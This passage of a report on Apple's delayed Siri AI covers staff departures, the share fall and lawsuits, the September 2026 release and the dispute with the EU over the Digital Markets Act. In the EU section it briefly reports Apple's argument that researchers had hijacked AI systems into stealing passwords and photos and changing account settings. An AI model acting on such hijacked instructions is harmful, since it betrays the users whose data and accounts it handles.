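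Privacy probably explains, at most, why personal context was further behind than the rest. A simpler explanation for that gap is that searching someone's personal data accurately is hard. Apple did not relax its stance on privacy to finish the feature, and Tom's Guide reported that its executives were still insisting in June 2026 that Siri AI shared no user information. The privacy rules may have delayed the feature, but they did not prevent its release.

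## Did staff departures contribute to the delay?

On 30 January, Bloomberg reported that Apple was losing people who worked on its AI models and on Siri. *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) named four researchers and a senior Siri executive. Bloomberg reported the trouble in testing twelve days later.

The four researchers came from Apple's Foundation Models team. Yinfei Yang left to start a company. Haoxuan You joined Meta's Superintelligence research arm, and Bailin Wang went to Meta to work on recommendations. Zirui Wang went to Google DeepMind, which was helping Apple build its next models. The full article in The Star, *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures*, gives no further detail of what the four had worked on.

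The executive was Stuart Bowers, who also went to Google DeepMind. He had helped lead Apple's failed self-driving car project before moving to Siri, where he ran the data, training and evaluation teams. In 2025 Apple gave him a larger job working on how Siri figures out its response to a user. Some of the faults that testers reported in early 2026 were close to that area, so his exit is the departure most worth examining as a possible cause of the delay.

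Bloomberg counted well over a dozen AI researchers who had left Apple in six months. It linked many of the exits to Apple's decision to use Google's technology, which had "rankled staff". Apple, Google and Meta declined to comment.

### How Rockwell came to run Siri

The upheaval had begun a year earlier, at the top of the company. Gurman described it in his Bloomberg newsletter on 7 June 2026, and 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup* quotes the main passages. Apple's executives met without Cook around early 2025, when Apple Intelligence had flopped and the new Siri was about to be late. They were soon trying to agree on what to recommend to him.

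John Giannandrea, who joined Apple in 2018 and led its AI work, was at the meeting. Cook already had little confidence in him. Rockwell, who had led development of Apple's Vision Pro headset, volunteered to fix Siri.

Rockwell expected to replace Giannandrea as head of all Apple's AI work. Federighi wanted him to run only Siri and report to Federighi rather than Cook. According to AppleInsider, Rockwell thought Federighi did not treat AI as important and began to back away from the job, but eventually took it on Federighi's terms. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, describes an earlier clash around 2019, when Rockwell called Federighi's approach to software too conservative and received a rebuke.

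Rockwell took over Siri in March 2025, the month Apple postponed the features. By late April he was replacing much of Siri's management with colleagues from the Vision Pro team. 9to5Mac's *Siri’s new boss is already making big internal changes, per report* lists the appointments. Ranjit Desai and Olivier Gutknecht came from the Vision Pro team, Desai to run much of Siri's engineering and Gutknecht to run its user experience. Two veteran software managers, Nate Begeman and Tom Duffy, joined to run the underlying architecture. Bowers received his larger role in the same reshuffle, and David Winarsky, a longtime Siri leader, took over a new group for voice and speech.

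Giannandrea stayed in charge of models and research for a few more months, but Apple also took its robotics team away from him. That April, Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* that employees had complained that a lax attitude was slowing engineering. These complaints came before the well-known departures to Meta and Google.

Apple (2025) announced on 1 December that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in spring 2026. In the same statement, it named Subramanya vice president of AI, in charge of its Foundation Models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. He had spent 16 years at Google, where he headed engineering for the Gemini assistant, and joined Apple from Microsoft. He too would report to Federighi, who now oversaw both Siri and the models it would use. Within days, Apple's heads of interface design, legal affairs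 and government relations were also leaving or stepping down, and a Bloomberg article in Fortune (2025) called the changes the company's biggest personnel shake-up in decades.

### The exits from the models team

The January departures followed others that had begun the previous summer. In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, who led the Foundation Models team of roughly 100 people, left for Meta, which had offered him tens of millions of dollars a year. His deputy, Tom Gunter, had left the month before. Zhifeng Chen took over and added a layer of managers between himself and the engineers. People close to the team thought Zirui Wang might become one of those managers (Gurman, 2025, *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree*).

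Money and the team's uncertain future were both reasons to leave. Apple's new Siri leadership was considering outside models while Pang's team was still building models for the new Siri. Several engineers told colleagues they planned to leave soon.

The Information also reported the researchers' grievances, according to MacRumors' summary. Federighi had concluded that Apple's own models did not perform well enough on devices. Some of the team believed he was blaming them for the models running inefficiently, when optimisation was his own department's responsibility. Others complained that they could not compete with outside models because nobody had told them clearly enough how Apple would use theirs. If the researchers were right, the poor coordination could have damaged the product as well as driving people away.

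Ke Yang, the head of Siri's web search project, also left Apple for Meta in October 2025, only weeks after taking charge of the Answers, Knowledge and Information team working on it. Bloomberg's *Apple's Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025) described that team as central to the planned Siri revamp.

### Changes after February 2026

Rockwell stayed long enough to finish the Siri upgrade. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that he had considered leaving or becoming an adviser, partly because he had reservations about working under Federighi. 9to5Mac's *Apple executive in charge of Siri revamp has considered stepping back* quotes Bloomberg's judgement that he was unlikely to go before the upgrade was complete. That month Apple named John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, as Cook's successor.

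In August, weeks before Siri AI came out, Apple cut about 100 people from its Siri and software groups, according to MacRumors' *Apple Guts Vision Pro Gaming and Immersive Video Teams, Trims Siri Staff* (2026). The cuts came too late to explain a delay in February. In November, MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026) reported that recent Siri layoffs had affected people working on the assistant's older infrastructure but spared those working on its newer AI systems. Apple would need the older group less once it had replaced the old Siri.

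Siri's leadership remained unsettled after the release. Gurman wrote in November that Ternus had pressed Federighi to speed up Apple's AI plans and go beyond "merely making necessary improvements to Siri" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026), Rockwell was again thinking of stepping down and might leave Apple altogether in 2027.

Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, reports that Subramanya and Marineau-Mes would probably divide Rockwell's duties. Rechsteiner also cites a reason for caution, Gurman's December 2025 report that Apple's chip chief, Johny Srouji, was considering leaving. Srouji contradicted this in a memo to staff and has since become chief hardware officer. Reports that an executive is considering leaving are much weaker evidence than reports that someone has left.

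### Did the exits slow the new Siri?

No published account appears to attribute the delay to the departures. Bloomberg came closest on 30 January, before the delay was public, when it wrote that the loss of talent was "complicating the company's efforts to engineer a turnaround", but it was referring to Apple's AI work in general. In October, Çıtak (2025), in *Apple AI executive Ke Yang jumps to Meta*, had described the exits as jeopardising the Siri revamp, but this was a warning about what might happen. AppleInsider noted at about the same time that there were no confirmed reports of how the departures had affected Apple's AI work. In February, Gurman suggested a different cause for the delay, Apple's strictness about privacy.

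The case for a link therefore rests on timing and on what Bowers did.

| Period | Staff changes | State of the new Siri |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Rockwell takes over Siri | Apple postpones the promised features |
| July 2025 | Pang leaves for Meta | Apple is aiming internally for March 2026 |
| October 2025 | Yang leaves for Meta | Testers have "concerns" about performance |
| Late 2025 | Giannandrea steps down; Subramanya arrives | Siri is so slow that staff expect a delay of months |
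| January to February 2026 | Bloomberg reports the exits of Bowers and four researchers | New faults appear, and Apple reworks its schedule |

Two of the reported faults, the misprocessed requests and the needless handovers to ChatGPT, closely match Bowers's responsibilities, because both are failures in working out how to respond. They also became known at about the time he left. He had been in the job since the previous spring and would have been hard to replace in the last weeks before a release.

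Bowers's exit probably did not create the faults, because a manager's resignation does not make code worse, but it could have slowed their repair and so made the March target harder to meet. Bloomberg did not report when he left or who took over his work, so even this effect is a guess. His job also had little to do with the fault that made Siri cut off fast speakers. Winarsky's group handled speech, and Winarsky was not among the people Bloomberg named.

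Work was already slow in late 2025, so the January departures probably weren't the original cause. Earlier departures could have contributed, since Pang had been gone for months by then and the loss of a leader can take that long to affect a team's work.

Yang left after a few weeks as head of the web search team, yet in February web search was one of the features that Gurman thought might still make iOS 26.4, while personal context had the poorest outlook. This is some evidence against the idea that departures were holding Siri back, since web search should then have been among the worst affected features. The comparison is imperfect, because searching the web is probably easier than reliably searching someone's private messages, and Yang may have been in charge too briefly for the departure to matter.

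The loss of the four researchers probably mattered less than that of Bowers. They were four of about 100 people on the team, though losing even a few specialists can do disproportionate harm. By January the Google agreement had also made Apple less dependent on the team, but Apple still needed the team for the models on its devices.

High turnover across the industry is a weaker reason to doubt that departures contributed to the delay. On the day Gurman reported Pang's move, he also reported that Meta had hired researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies kept releasing new models. A company can therefore lose researchers and still deliver. But OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Apple and could better withstand the losses, and none of these reports compares how many people each company lost.

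Trouble with Siri may also have caused some of the exits. Bowers would have known how badly the software was running in late 2025, and an engineer with an offer from Google has less reason to stay on a project that is going wrong. The Google agreement could also have contributed to both the exits and the faults, by upsetting the models team and by forcing engineers to fit Siri to a different model. The two would then have appeared together even if neither had caused the other.

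Apple had already missed a Siri deadline before these departures, which is the best evidence that it could miss one without them. In March 2025, when Pang, Bowers and the four researchers were all still at Apple, the first version of the new Siri was too unreliable to release.

The reshuffle that followed is more likely to have caused delay than the January 2026 departures. It put Vision Pro managers in charge of much of Siri just as Apple abandoned the first architecture, so they had to learn the product while replacing its foundations. Gurman's June account presents that change of leadership as the start of the recovery, and it may well have been, even if it made the March 2026 target harder to meet.

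## What did the delay cost Apple in the market and in court?

Apple's shares fell 5 per cent on 12 February 2026, the day after Bloomberg's report, and the company lost about $200 billion in market value. In May Apple signed a $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who had sued over the missing Siri features. Neither figure is a fair measure of what the delay reported in February cost Apple, because much of the fall in the shares had other causes and Apple had agreed to the settlement in principle two months before the report.

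### The fall of 12 February

Apple's shares had risen by as much as 2.4 per cent on 11 February, and were still up 1.1 per cent shortly after Bloomberg published its report. They closed at $275.50 that day and $261.73 the next, according to MEXC (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news. The second day was their worst since April 2025 and left them more than 3 per cent down for the year. Munene, in *Apple (AAPL) Stock Falls on New Timeline for Siri 2.0*, gives the same closing price and a loss of $13.77 a share, or about $202 billion across Apple's roughly 14.7 billion shares.

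Munene also reports that the shares traded between $260.18 and $275.72 on 12 February. The high, which most likely came near the opening, was slightly above the previous day's close of $275.50. Investors had known about Gurman's report since the previous afternoon, so if it alone had caused the 5 per cent fall, the shares should have opened well below that close. This is not proof, because some investors may have needed time to read the coverage and decide, but a slide during the day fits a mixture of causes better than a single piece of overnight news.

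### The FTC letter and the falling market

Apple had received a second piece of bad news on 11 February, a letter to Cook from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. According to *Apple Shares Slip as FTC Scrutiny and Siri Delays Spotlight Regulatory Pressure* (2026), Ferguson cited accusations that Apple News, the company's news app, favoured left-leaning outlets over conservative ones, and called on Apple to review how it selects stories.

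Ferguson relied on a January study by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog. TechSpot reported that most of the content in the study came from outlets the group described as liberal, including the Associated Press. President Trump had shared a newspaper article about the study the day before the FTC acted.

The letter probably did less damage than the Siri report, because it asked for a review and Apple News is a small part of Apple's business. But investors may have worried more about a hostile regulator than about the app. Both pieces of news arrived on the same day, so closing prices can't separate their effects. Both heise and Singh (2026), in *Apple Stock Plummets 5% on AI Delay, News App Scrutiny*, named the two together as causes of the fall.

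Most other technology shares fell on 12 February too. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that investors were selling companies they thought AI might harm and that AppLovin, an advertising technology company, lost nearly a fifth of its value. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.6 per cent, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 2 per cent. *US stocks fall as tech slides and treasury yields drop* (Virginia Business, 2026), a Reuters report, said that the S&P 500's technology sector fell 2.7 per cent and that investors were cautious ahead of inflation figures due the next day.

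Subtracting the market's fall from Apple's gives a simple estimate of the part that was specific to Apple.

| Comparison | Its fall | Apple's additional fall | Equivalent in Apple's market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.6% | 3.4 points | About $140 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 2.0% | 3.0 points | About $120 billion |
| S&P 500 technology sector | 2.7% | 2.3 points | About $90 billion |

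On these figures, the general market accounts for between a third and just over half of Apple's fall. The rest includes any loss caused by the FTC letter, but even if the letter had no effect, the Siri report cost shareholders much less than $200 billion.

The estimate understates how much of the fall was specific to Apple, for two reasons. First, Apple is so large that its fall pulled the indices down with it. If it made up a fifth of the technology sector, for example, the other companies in the sector fell by only about 2.1 per cent on average, and Apple's additional fall was 2.9 points rather than 2.3. Second, the effect of the Siri news can't be fully separated from the market's mood, because a report that Apple's AI assistant is late again will do more harm when investors are looking for companies that AI might leave behind than it would on a calm day.

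### The reaction in March 2025

The shares had fallen by a similar amount after Apple postponed the features in March 2025. On Monday 10 March, the first trading day after the announcement, investingLive's *Apple delays Siri AI updates. Stock approaches 200 day MA* (2025) reported them down 4.18 per cent at $229.07. But the whole market fell that day. The S&P 500 closed 2.7 per cent lower and the Nasdaq 4 per cent lower, which leaves only between 0.2 and 1.5 points specific to Apple. The comparison is rough because Apple's figure is from the middle of the session and the index figures are from the close.

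By this measure, investors reacted more strongly to the 2026 report, which relied on anonymous sources, than to Apple's own admission in 2025. The FTC letter may explain some of the difference. Investors had also read for months that the new Siri would arrive in March 2026, and a second delay gave them more reason to doubt the next date.

The damage to Apple's shares in 2025 may also have been spread over several days. Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors suing Apple, says that the bank Morgan Stanley then downgraded Apple because of the delay. Morgan Stanley cited a consumer survey suggesting that fewer people would upgrade to the iPhone 16, and the law firm blames the downgrade for another sharp fall in the shares. The firm has an interest in tying as much of the loss as possible to Siri, but bank forecasts of weaker iPhone sales do tend to move Apple's shares.

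### The shares after February

Siri affected Apple's shares again on 8 June, when the company presented Siri AI without a definite launch date. The shares fell by nearly 2 per cent in their worst day in almost three weeks, according to Stocktwits' *Apple WWDC 2026* (2026). At the end of July, Fortune ran an Associated Press story on Cook's last quarter as chief executive under a headline about record iPhone sales and another fall in the stock.

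Those sales are some evidence that the delay had not driven many customers away. The later share price is a poor guide to what the February report cost Apple, because by the summer investors were also weighing the company's sales, its change of chief executive and the state of the AI industry. Neither a recovery nor a further fall would prove whether they had forgiven the delay.

### The consumer lawsuit

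Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in federal court in California on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the company postponed the Siri features. The court later combined his case with seven similar ones. The joint complaint ran to more than 200 pages and named 69 plaintiffs.

The buyers accused Apple of advertising Siri features that did not yet exist, and said they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known (Clarkson Law Firm, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, 2026). One advertisement showed the actor Bella Ramsey using the new Siri. The National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertising claims, had found that Apple's phrase "available now" gave the impression that the updated Siri was available when the phones launched.

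Apple asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025, arguing that the buyers had not shown that they relied on its statements about Siri. It also denied misleading anyone, saying that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the outset that the features would arrive over time. Its June 2024 press release mostly supports that last claim, apart from some of the picture captions.

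The two sides settled before the judge ruled on that request. MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) dates the agreement to May 2026, while The Next Web puts it in "late last year". Both dates fit the court filings, which show that the parties reached an agreement in principle on 8 December 2025, on their second day of talks with a mediator, and told the court ten days later. They then argued over the details, returned to the mediator in March and signed on 5 May.

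The settlement therefore resulted from Apple's 2024 advertising and the postponement of March 2025, not from the delay that Bloomberg reported in February. But a release in March 2026 would have strengthened Apple's defense if the agreement had collapsed, because Apple argued that buyers would have no damages left to claim once it delivered the features. The buyers' lawyers took this argument seriously, citing a case against Hewlett-Packard in which a court refused to let customers sue as a group after a software update had given them what they had paid for.

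### How the lawyers valued the missing features

The settlement covers about 37 million phones. It applies to US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model, including the 16e, in the United States between 10 June 2024, the day Apple previewed the new Siri, and 29 March 2025. Phones bought for resale are excluded.

To value the missing features, an expert for the buyers ran a conjoint survey, in which people choose repeatedly between versions of a product with different features and prices. A statistician then works out from their choices how much each feature is worth to them. In this survey, changing "Basic Siri" to "an AI Enhanced Siri" added 5.5 per cent to the value of an iPhone. The average phone cost about $1,110, which put the overpayment at $61.06 per buyer, or $2.26 billion in total.

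The settlement is about 11 per cent of the $2.26 billion that the buyers could at most have hoped to win. That maximum was calculated as if Apple would never deliver the features, and the lawyers acknowledged that a late feature might justify less compensation than a missing one. Their survey also measured what people said they would choose, which may differ from what they do in a shop. The payment is small for Apple, at a quarter of what it reportedly planned to pay each year for Google's models.

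### What each buyer may receive

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) sets a standard payment of $25 per phone, which can rise to $95 if few people claim or fall if many do. Claimants must confirm that they expected a Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. If the settlement takes effect, Apple cannot get any of the money back, however few people claim.

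The lawyers may ask for up to $70 million in fees, almost six times the $11.9 million value they put on their hours up to May. If the court grants that sum, along with expenses, administration costs and $2,000 for each named plaintiff, about $174 million will remain for buyers. The table shows how the payment would then depend on the number of claims.

| Phones claimed | Share of eligible phones | Payment for each phone |
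|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million or fewer | Up to 5% | $95 |
| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37 million | 100% | Under $5 |

Most people entitled to such payments never claim them. The lawyers listed four comparable settlements. In three of them, fewer than 4 per cent of eligible people claimed, and at that rate every claimant here would receive the maximum. In the fourth, over faulty Nexus phones, 18 per cent claimed, which would reduce the payment here to about $26.

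*What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that in November the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive the full $61.06, "if not more". The figures above imply that the lawyers expected claims for at most about 2.8 million phones. Buyers who claim may therefore recover the full value the experts put on the missing features, while most buyers receive nothing.

### Apple's position and the state of court approval

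Apple denies any wrongdoing. It told Reuters, in a statement quoted by Lake, that it had settled "to resolve claims related to the availability of two additional features". It had described three such features in June 2024. The settlement bars the buyers' lawyers from publicly suggesting that Apple has admitted liability or that anyone has proved the allegations.

Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) makes no finding on whether Apple broke the law. Five plaintiffs objected that the deal treated all buyers alike even though some had much more valuable claims. Wise disagreed, reasoning that the Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone.

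The claims website opened in September. AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026) gives 21 December as the deadline for claims, which is also the last day for buyers to object or to leave the settlement and keep their right to sue. Apple may cancel the agreement if more buyers leave than a limit the two sides have kept confidential.

Nobody will receive any money in 2026. Wise first scheduled the final approval hearing for September 2027, then moved it up to 24 February 2027. If Wise approves the settlement and nobody appeals, payments should follow within a few months. If Wise rejects it and the parties can't agree on changes, the money goes back to Apple, less what the administrator has spent, and the lawsuit resumes. Apple could then argue that it has delivered the features, an argument it could not make when it signed the settlement.

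### The shareholder suit

The consumer settlement does not affect the claims of Apple's investors, who began suing over the Siri delay in June 2025. The case that South Korea's National Pension Service now leads began on 25 July, when a pension fund from Coral Springs, Florida, accused Apple of inflating its share price. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over App Sales Commissions, Siri AI Delay* (2025), the fund said Apple had promoted its AI features too early and had charged a commission on purchases outside the App Store despite the legal risk.

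The commission is unrelated to Siri. The games company Epic asked a judge to enforce an earlier order against Apple because of it, and on 30 April 2025 the judge found that Apple had violated the order. Apple's shares fell after that ruling too, so any damages or settlement in this case would cover losses from more than the Siri delay.

The National Pension Service's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed on 28 January, names Cook and Federighi among the defendants. To win, the investors must show that Apple misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They must therefore separate the effect of the Siri news from everything else that was moving the shares, as must anyone trying to explain the fall of 12 February. The general market slump of 10 March 2025 will make this harder.

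Apple told the court that many large companies saw their shares rise and fall in 2025, and that blaming fraud for its own temporary falls was "a massive and unsupported leap", Firstpost reported. Against the App Store claim, Apple argued that it had never guaranteed its procedures for obeying the order would be "foolproof", according to 9to5Mac.

Apple asked the court to dismiss the investors' case on 25 February 2026, and by August the two sides had finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz. Firstpost put the losses at issue at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the consumer case involved, but that figure reflects how far the shares fell, not what a court would award. The suit covers the period from 3 May 2024 to 1 May 2025, so shareholders can't use it to recover what they lost on 12 February 2026. Other shareholders are suing separately on Apple's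 behalf over the Siri delay, and the consumer settlement does not affect that case either.

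## When and where did the new Siri reach users?

On 14 September 2026, Apple released the Siri features it had advertised in 2024, in English and with a beta label. The two spring updates that Gurman discussed in February contained none of them. In early December, Siri AI was still unavailable in China, and people in the European Union apparently could not use it on an iPhone or iPad.

### The spring updates

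Apple released the first beta of iOS 26.4 to developers and public testers on 17 February, six days after Gurman's report. MacRumors found no new Siri features in it but thought a later beta might add some. The finished update, released on 24 March, had none either. The Washington Times (2026) listed its contents that day. The main addition was Playlist Playground, an AI feature that turns a written description into an Apple Music playlist, which Apple labelled a beta. Most of the other changes were minor, such as eight new emoji and a way to mark reminders as urgent.

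iOS 26.5 went the same way. Its first beta lacked the new Siri, and so did the version that Apple released on 11 May. Customers never got the preview of personal context that Apple's staff could reportedly switch on.

Reporters gradually came to expect the new Siri in iOS 27. In March, The Washington Times suggested that Apple might present the assistant at WWDC, which would put the release in about September. After the first iOS 26.5 beta, iDrop News wrote in *Siri 2.0 Skips the First iOS 26.5 Beta* that attention was turning to Campo and iOS 27. It added that Apple could wait until iOS 27.2, which iDrop News expected in December, and still keep its promise of a 2026 launch. By 19 May, eight days after iOS 26.5 came out, MacRumors was treating iOS 27 as the expected release in *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026).

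### From the June announcement to the September release

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June, almost two years after it first previewed the features. Developers could install it that day on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset, and Apple promised an Apple Watch version in a later beta. Public testers would get it in July. Apple promised everyone else an autumn release, without giving a date, and said that Siri AI would still be in beta then, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released*. TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* reported that users would have to join a waiting list in the phone's settings. Apple announced the 14 September release date at its iPhone event on 9 September.

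iPhone users can now also start Siri by swiping down from the Dynamic Island, the black cut-out at the top of the screen. On the iPad and Mac, it shares the Spotlight search box. The Camera app has a Siri mode that answers questions about whatever is in view, and Apple's examples include splitting a bill and getting nutritional information about a plate of food. In Mail and Messages, Siri can imitate the way the user normally writes to a particular person. Someone who always sends a manager short bullet points will get a draft in short bullet points.

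The table matches each item in Gurman's February schedule to the release that delivered it.

| Feature | Earliest release Gurman named | Release that delivered it | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal context | iOS 26.5 | iOS 27 | Answers from messages, emails, photos and any other apps whose developers support it |
| Advanced in-app actions | None | iOS 27 | Tasks such as editing and sharing a set of photos |
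| Onscreen awareness | None | iOS 27 | Answers about whatever is on the screen |
| Web search | iOS 26.4 | iOS 27 | Written answers based on current information from the web |
| Image generation | iOS 26.4 | iOS 27 | New picture-making and editing tools in Image Playground |
| Campo, the chatbot version | iOS 27 | iOS 27 | Long conversations and a Siri app that stores them |

All six features arrived together. Web search and image generation, which had seemed most likely to launch in March, came out almost six months after iOS 26.4. Apple may have held them back to release everything at once, or they may not have been ready either.

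Two of the matches are loose. Gurman had listed image generation among the new Siri's features, but according to PhoneArena, iOS 27 users make lifelike pictures in Image Playground itself, and Apple's June announcement listed that app separately from Siri AI. The match between Campo and the Siri app is an inference from their similar descriptions. There is less doubt about the features promised in 2024. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* concluded from the summer betas that Apple had delivered them and had also made Siri a viable competitor to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

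### Languages and later updates

Siri AI worked only in English at first. At the September event, Apple said it would add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month*. Apple announced the additional languages on 26 October. Apple Intelligence as a whole supports 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Several of these, including German, Italian and Chinese, were not in the October plan for Siri AI.

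Apple released iOS 27.2 on the same day. The update lets Siri recall earlier conversations, so a user can ask for the name of a restaurant Siri recommended the week before. Until then, users had to look through the history in the Siri app. iOS 27.2.1 followed on 9 November with security fixes, including one for a flaw that could let an attacker join a group chat in iMessage.

Siri AI also reached a new kind of device on 13 November, when Apple began selling HomeView, which it describes as a way to enjoy entertainment and manage the home. HomeView seems to be the smart home display that Apple had reportedly postponed in March. Later in November, MacRumors reported that a HomeView update fixed bugs in Siri.

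iOS 27.3 is the next update. Apple gave developers a third beta on 1 December, and Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) reported that the finished version was due that month. The main additions listed by Qureshi (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Is Finally Coming to China in iOS 27.3*, are audio features for the Apple Watch, a redesigned Health app and AI tools for China. None of them changes Siri AI.

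### Which devices can run it

On iPhones, Siri AI requires a 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max, or any iPhone 16 or later model. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with an A17 Pro, and the Vision Pro. Apple Watch owners need a Series 10, Ultra 2, SE 3 or newer model, and a supported iPhone nearby.

Every phone in the $250 million consumer settlement is on this list, so the buyers who complained of missing features can now use Siri AI if they still own the phone. None of those phones can run AFM 3 Core Advanced, the largest of Apple's on-device models. In June, Apple listed only three phones that could, the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max. It also listed iPads with an M4 chip or later and Macs with an M3 or later, provided they have at least 12 GB of memory. The Vision Pro with an M5 chip can run the model too.

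The difference is modest for most people. The larger model gives Siri more expressive voices with adjustable pace and tone, and more accurate dictation that adds punctuation and formatting. The standard iPhone 17 lacks these features but still has personal context, onscreen awareness and in-app actions.

### Usage limits

Requests that need Apple's server models also count towards a daily limit, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, raise the limit. Apple gave no numbers at the September event and does not seem to have published any since, so customers can't tell in advance how much a subscription would add.

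Setting a timer should never use up the allowance, but long pieces of writing might. Apple warns on its product page that limits may apply when Siri writes for the user. Apple hasn't explained whether a personal request sent to a server also counts. If it does, people with older phones could reach the limit sooner, since their phones may rely on the servers more often.

### Why iPhones in the European Union don't have it

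The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law meant to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated Apple as one of these "gatekeepers" for the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same operating system functions that its own services use. If Siri AI can search a user's messages and operate other apps, Apple must let rival assistants do so too.

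*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that Apple could offer Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro in the EU because the Commission has not designated their operating systems. On 8 June, Apple promised Siri AI to Watch owners in the EU in its main press release but ruled it out in a separate statement about the DMA, because the Watch depends on an iPhone that has Siri AI. The DMA statement was correct, and Apple's Irish website lists the Watch among the exclusions. The restriction covers the 27 member states, not Britain or Switzerland. It also prevents app makers in the EU from testing the new Siri functions on an iPhone.

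Apple based its case on security. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), it argued that under regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law, it would have to give any other assistant nearly unlimited access to the phone as soon as it launched Siri AI. That assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and operate any app without the user's continuing oversight. Apple pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to change account settings.

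Apple said it had designed an alternative called Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let other assistants safely use the same functions as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and all the company's other proposals. Federighi accused the regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively" and said there was no timeline for a launch.

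The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision was Apple's alone, because "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". He said that instead of looking for a solution that complied with the law, Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He added that the Commission would not grant exemptions, just as a police officer would not excuse a driver from the speed limit. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him at greater length, including his response to the security argument, which was that Apple itself had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

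The European Commission gave a fuller written answer in its *EU Citizens Q&A*. It said that rival assistants would get equivalent access only "subject to user consent", and that Apple had made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law, only a request for an exemption of 18 months or more. The Commission feared that such a head start would entrench Apple in the new market for AI assistants, the kind of outcome the DMA is supposed to prevent. It also wrote that it was not for Apple to choose which AI tools EU citizens could use.

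Apple calls the 18 months a gradual introduction, and the Commission calls the same period an exemption. Either term fits, since Siri AI would have had abilities that its rivals lacked during that time, so the main disagreement is over whether rivals must have equal access from the first day. It is harder to judge whether Trusted System Agent was a serious proposal, because neither side's statement describes it in detail.

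The Commission is right that the DMA does not forbid the launch, but Apple would risk a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it launched Siri AI without complying. Apple is right that a hijacked assistant could do great harm, but this applies equally to Siri AI, which also reads messages from strangers. The DMA allows a gatekeeper to protect its system with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", so Apple's claim that it would have to open the phone without essential protections looks too strong. The claim would be fair only if the Commission had rejected the protections and not just the delay. Apple has a better argument about what happens to the data once a rival has it. The rival would not have to process it on anything like Private Cloud Compute, and a user who agrees to share years of messages may not realise this.

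Google faces similar demands. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to assistants that compete with Gemini. In April it proposed that those assistants be able to send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo.

Apple has reversed itself in a dispute over the DMA before. In February 2024 it said it would stop supporting home-screen web apps on iPhones in the EU, citing security and privacy, but it dropped the plan two weeks later after talks with the Commission. That case is only a weak guide to this one, because Apple just had to keep an existing feature, while Siri AI would require it to build new access for competitors.

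Talks continued over the summer. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a video call on 30 June between Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, but gave no sign of a launch. The two sides were still at odds when Apple released iOS 27. In mid-October, *Apple Intelligence llegará a China con iOS 27.3 tras dos años* (Luis A., 2026) reported that iPhones and iPads in the EU still lacked Siri AI. Apple's main news announcements up to mid-November do not include an EU launch, and there was no sign of an agreement by early December.

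### Why China is waiting

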